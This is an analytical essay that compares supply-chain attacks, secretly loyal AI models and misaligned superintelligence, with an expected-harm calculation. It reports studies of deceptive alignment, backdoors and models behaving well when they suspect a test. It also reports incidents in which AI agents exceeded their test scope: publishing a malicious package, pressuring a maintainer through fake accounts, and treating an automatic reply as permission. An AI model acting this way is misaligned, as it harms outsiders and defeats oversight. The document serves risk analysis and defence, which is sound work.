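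Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) provides newer evidence on containment. It describes a December test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no login credentials for the company's Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of its research division. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

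AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. The network was small, it had no real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more general doubt by separating capability from power. A system that can plan a brilliant attack still needs accounts, machines and money, and people decide whether to provide them. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum post, tentatively doubts a scenario in which hundreds of millions of AI workers turn on their employers, because it seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of events. Believers in the superintelligence argument answer that people keep giving AI systems access because it is useful,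 and that a clever enough system could obtain the rest by hacking or persuasion. Zero Energy offers limited support for the claim about hacking.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that humanity could permanently lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could lead to human extinction. Extinction would be irreversible, whereas a company can rebuild its servers from a backup after an attack.

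The size of the harm alone can't settle the argument, because anyone can invent a disaster with enormous stakes and a tiny probability. Those who worry about superintelligence deny that its probability is tiny, and Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about thirty years at 10% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor have replied that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory for calculating them.

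### Does "more likely" mean "more important"?

A common way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

$$
\text{expected harm} = p \times h
$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an outcome over some period and $h$ is the harm if it happens. Comparing priorities also requires $r$, the share of the expected harm that a fixed budget would remove. The expected harm prevented is then $p \times h \times r$.

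Every input in this table is an assumption chosen to illustrate the calculation. One unit of harm could stand for one serious attack on a widely used package.

| | Supply-chain attacks | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over 30 years (assumed) | 95% | 0.5% |
| Harm if it happens (assumed) | 100 units | 100,000 units |
| Expected harm | 95 units | 500 units |
| Share removed by a fixed budget (assumed) | 30% | 1% |
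| Harm prevented | 28.5 units | 5 units |

In this example, supply-chain attacks are 190 times more likely, but their expected harm is less than a fifth as large, so the more likely risk is not necessarily the more important one. However, the same budget prevents more harm when spent on supply-chain security, because its defences are assumed to work better.

Reasonable people disagree about the inputs by far more than the small changes that would reverse these results. If the probability of a superintelligence disaster were below 0.095%, supply-chain attacks would have the higher expected harm. If the budget could remove more than 5.7% of the superintelligence risk instead of 1%, work on superintelligence would prevent more harm than work on supply-chain attacks. With Hinton's lower figure of 10%, expected harm from superintelligence would rise to 10,000 units, and removing 1% of it would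 prevent 100 units.

Some people would also reject multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, because doing so can let a tiny chance of a vast loss outweigh a near-certain moderate one.

The table counts the two risks as separate, which understates the value of protecting the supply chain. Suppose that 10% of the superintelligence risk starts with someone tampering with a model's training, and that the supply-chain budget removes 30% of that part too. It would prevent another $500 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 = 15$ units. The size of the overlap depends on whether hidden goals are likely to come from people or from training itself.

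### Deceptive alignment

In deceptive alignment, a model has acquired a goal that its developers don't want, understands that they would change it if they noticed, and therefore behaves well until it can act safely. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In the formula for a backdoor, the trigger test would become, in simplified form,

$$
T(s) =
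\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } q(s) < \tau \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $q(s)$ is the model's estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop it in situation $s$, and $\tau$ is the highest chance it would accept. During training $q(s)$ is high, so $T$ equals 0 and the model behaves well. The training program then has no bad behaviour to penalise.

But unlike a planted backdoor, deceptive alignment has no author who chose the trigger and might confess to it or leave notes. Its payload could be whatever served the model's goal at the time. A tester also can't activate the behaviour by simply typing in a trigger, and would have to make the test look like real use.

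*Sleeper Agents* bears on whether such behaviour would survive safety training, but the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. There is much less evidence that it arises naturally. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed several models in a simulated hacking task where the models could attack an uninvolved person. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack the person in the runs they analysed. They think this may be partly because the model more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment.

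This behaviour depends on whether the model suspects a test, but it doesn't establish a hidden goal. The suspicion might just trigger behaviour learned in safety training, as a driver who isn't planning a crime still slows down on seeing a police car. Either way, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

### Secret loyalties

Someone plants a secret loyalty in a model, as they would a backdoor, but the model may then decide for itself how to serve that person. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., Forethought, 2025) lists secret loyalties as one of three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Its example is a fully autonomous military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. The other two ways are replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to one leader, and reserving superhuman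 capabilities for a few people.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) sorts secret loyalties by how often they are active and how freely the model chooses its actions. A narrow loyalty might make a model bypass its normal refusals when a task benefits its principal, the person or group it serves. A model with a broad loyalty would constantly look for chances to help its principal and take them whenever it was unlikely to be caught.

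Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train the intended loyalty, the model can hide it, and the model has enough ability and access to act on it. Training could go wrong if the loyalty spread beyond what the attacker intended. For instance, an attacker who tried to make a model subtly favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects might produce one that praised dictators in general, which people would notice. But he sees little evidence that this problem will stop attackers for long.

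He worries most about the point when AI systems can do AI research by themselves. A secretly loyal model could then train its loyalty into its successors, much as Thompson's compiler put its backdoor into every new compiler. He expects an attacker to tell an automated researcher to do the difficult work. The loyalty would also have to survive later training. If someone inserted it in month nine of a year-long training run, the last three months of legitimate training might erase it, unless the model had also learned to resist correction.

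Researchers have built limited versions of secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests on models of three sizes, in which auditors could question the models but not examine their weights. The auditors did better when they knew the principal, but they still detected few of the loyalties. Monitoring the training data reliably found the poisoned examples, which helps a developer who has the data but not a customer who receives only the weights. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, nobody has settled whether current methods can produce broader loyalties, in which the model judges for itself when and how to act.

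The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in real use can defer to one person without telling its users, but not that anyone intended it to.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an always-active loyalty has no fixed trigger to reconstruct, so trigger inversion would be useless against it.

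Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by itself, and gives five reasons. The right-hand column of the table gives the main weakness of each.

| Advantage for defenders | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| They may be able to run the attacker's training method themselves and learn what traces it leaves | Banerjee claims only that this is possible |
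| They can monitor the instructions that people give to automated researchers | An insider may be able to bypass the monitoring |
| Models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another | One company's models may be far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee considers more likely than not |
| Catching an attacker can stop that person from trying again | Governments are hard to expel from a network or prosecute |
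| There are few likely principals: about 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 if all relevant insiders count | Audits found few loyalties even with the principal's name |

The first reason is a real difference between the two problems, because there is no known method of producing natural misalignment that defenders could copy and study. *How do secret loyalties differ* adds that an outside attacker must tamper with something, such as training data or an audit, at points that defenders control. Access controls and requiring several people to approve each change can therefore prevent the attack, whereas misalignment could arise even if everyone followed the rules.

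Banerjee's claim that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than natural misalignment is too strong. They probably are easier when the attacker is an outsider or an ordinary employee. But he worries most about company leaders and governments, and he notes that senior staff can bypass security and monitoring. If a chief executive plants the loyalty, the defenders work for the attacker, whereas a naturally misaligned model would at least start without a human accomplice in charge of the logs.

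A misaligned AI could also do the tampering. The research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists such an AI as a possible attacker, alongside hackers and employees. No AI agent is yet known to have poisoned another model's training, but agents have attacked ordinary software supply chains.

### The package that Anthropic's model published

On 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It had checked 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and found the break-ins in six. Each model had to break into a fictional company to find secret information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a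 misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test.

In one run, a model called Mythos 5 found fictional setup instructions for new employees that included installing a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

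Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing on the real internet was "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and didn't reconsider when the package began running on other people's machines.

Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. The false information in the prompt supports this reading. Still, Anthropic was judging its own model, and it accepts that Mythos 5 did not behave well in going to such lengths to publish the package.

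AISI had a similar incident the same month. It found that agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It did not complete its assigned task in any of these runs. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes this to alert people, the platforms' defences and exhausted token budgets. The programmer Simon Willison found the result unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters that block cyberattacks.

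The later investigation makes it harder to blame the test environment alone. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the incident in a simulation, starting from the summary the harness had written to help Mythos 5 continue a long job. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. When asked directly, the model usually agreed that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

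Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said attacking would cause harm. The researchers describe Mythos 5's behaviour as consistent with motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. This also makes monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads the reasoning may find a plausible excuse.

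### AISI's simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September, before that investigation appeared, AISI had reported on whether GPT-6 Astra and two earlier OpenAI models would attack outsiders in similar situations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 100 simulated security challenges, with five runs of each. In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the response to every command, so no real system was at risk. AISI again switched off the filters that would normally block attacks.

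In some runs, GPT-6 Astra worked out that the target used an open-source component, created a false identity and tried to get malicious code into that component, although the summary of earlier work didn't suggest attacking a supply chain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports complete attacks in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

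Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra requested permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs.

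The 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack in normal use. AISI wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and removed a safeguard that might have stopped it. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. Another problem is that the model often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes gave that as its reason for attacking. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues point out that it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that the attacks broke its instructions either way.

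OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from different tests. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be true, because a model can improve on average but get worse in a narrow set of hard situations. AISI's result is more relevant to companies that give agents difficult security work, because its scenarios are closer to that work.

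None of these cases is evidence that a superintelligence exists or that one would seek power. The models were far from superhuman at everything, since some runs stalled on a test meant to distinguish people from computers. People had assigned them a hacking task, and they carried out the attacks to complete it. But the cases weaken the assumption that every supply-chain attack begins with a malicious person. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* accordingly plans for severe cyber harm both from criminals who misuse a model and from unauthorised actions by the model itself.

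These incidents also support a modest part of the superintelligence argument, that a system can harm outsiders through determined pursuit of an assigned goal, without a grand aim of its own. A permanent loss of human control would still require much greater capability, lasting access to resources and the failure of everyone trying to stop the system. The incidents provide no evidence for that combination.

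### How the three dangers compare

Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels: controlled experiments, observations of unmodified real systems, confirmed real incidents, and hypotheses without a reproducible observation. On that scale, malicious packages count as confirmed incidents, backdoors in language-model weights as controlled experiments, and a takeover by a superintelligence as a hypothesis. He warns that evidence for each step in a chain of events does not show that the whole chain has occurred. This applies equally to a dormant backdoor that wipes thousands of companies' data and to a superintelligence that escapes control.

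Many defences, such as a sandbox, a short list of permissions and an offline backup, are useful against all three dangers, whether a harmful action came from a criminal, an executive or a training accident. They are likely to weaken as the AI system becomes more capable, because it could find flaws the engineers missed or persuade an administrator to help. Banerjee thinks a superintelligent schemer could get past any monitoring. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence instead of better containment.

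| | Supply-chain attack | Secret loyalty | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of intent | Usually a criminal or a government, sometimes an agent pursuing a task | A person or group who trains the model to serve them | The system's own goals, which nobody planted |
| Capability needed | Available now | Available now for narrow versions, but a catastrophe would need much more capable AI | Far beyond any existing system |
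| Evidence so far | Confirmed attacks with ordinary malware, laboratory demonstrations of weight backdoors | Laboratory models, and one deployed model that deferred to a person for unknown reasons | Theoretical arguments, and unwanted behaviour in weaker models |
| Worst harm | Theft or destruction of data across many organisations | A small group seizes power | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |
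| Detectability | Good for known malware, poor for an untriggered weight backdoor | Poor from questioning the model, better from monitoring its training data | Unknown, and probably worse as the system gets better at recognising tests |
| Useful defences | Pinned components, limited permissions, isolation and protected backups | Controls on training, shared approval of changes, independent audits and checks by other companies' models | Alignment research, strict limits on access, and slowing or halting development |
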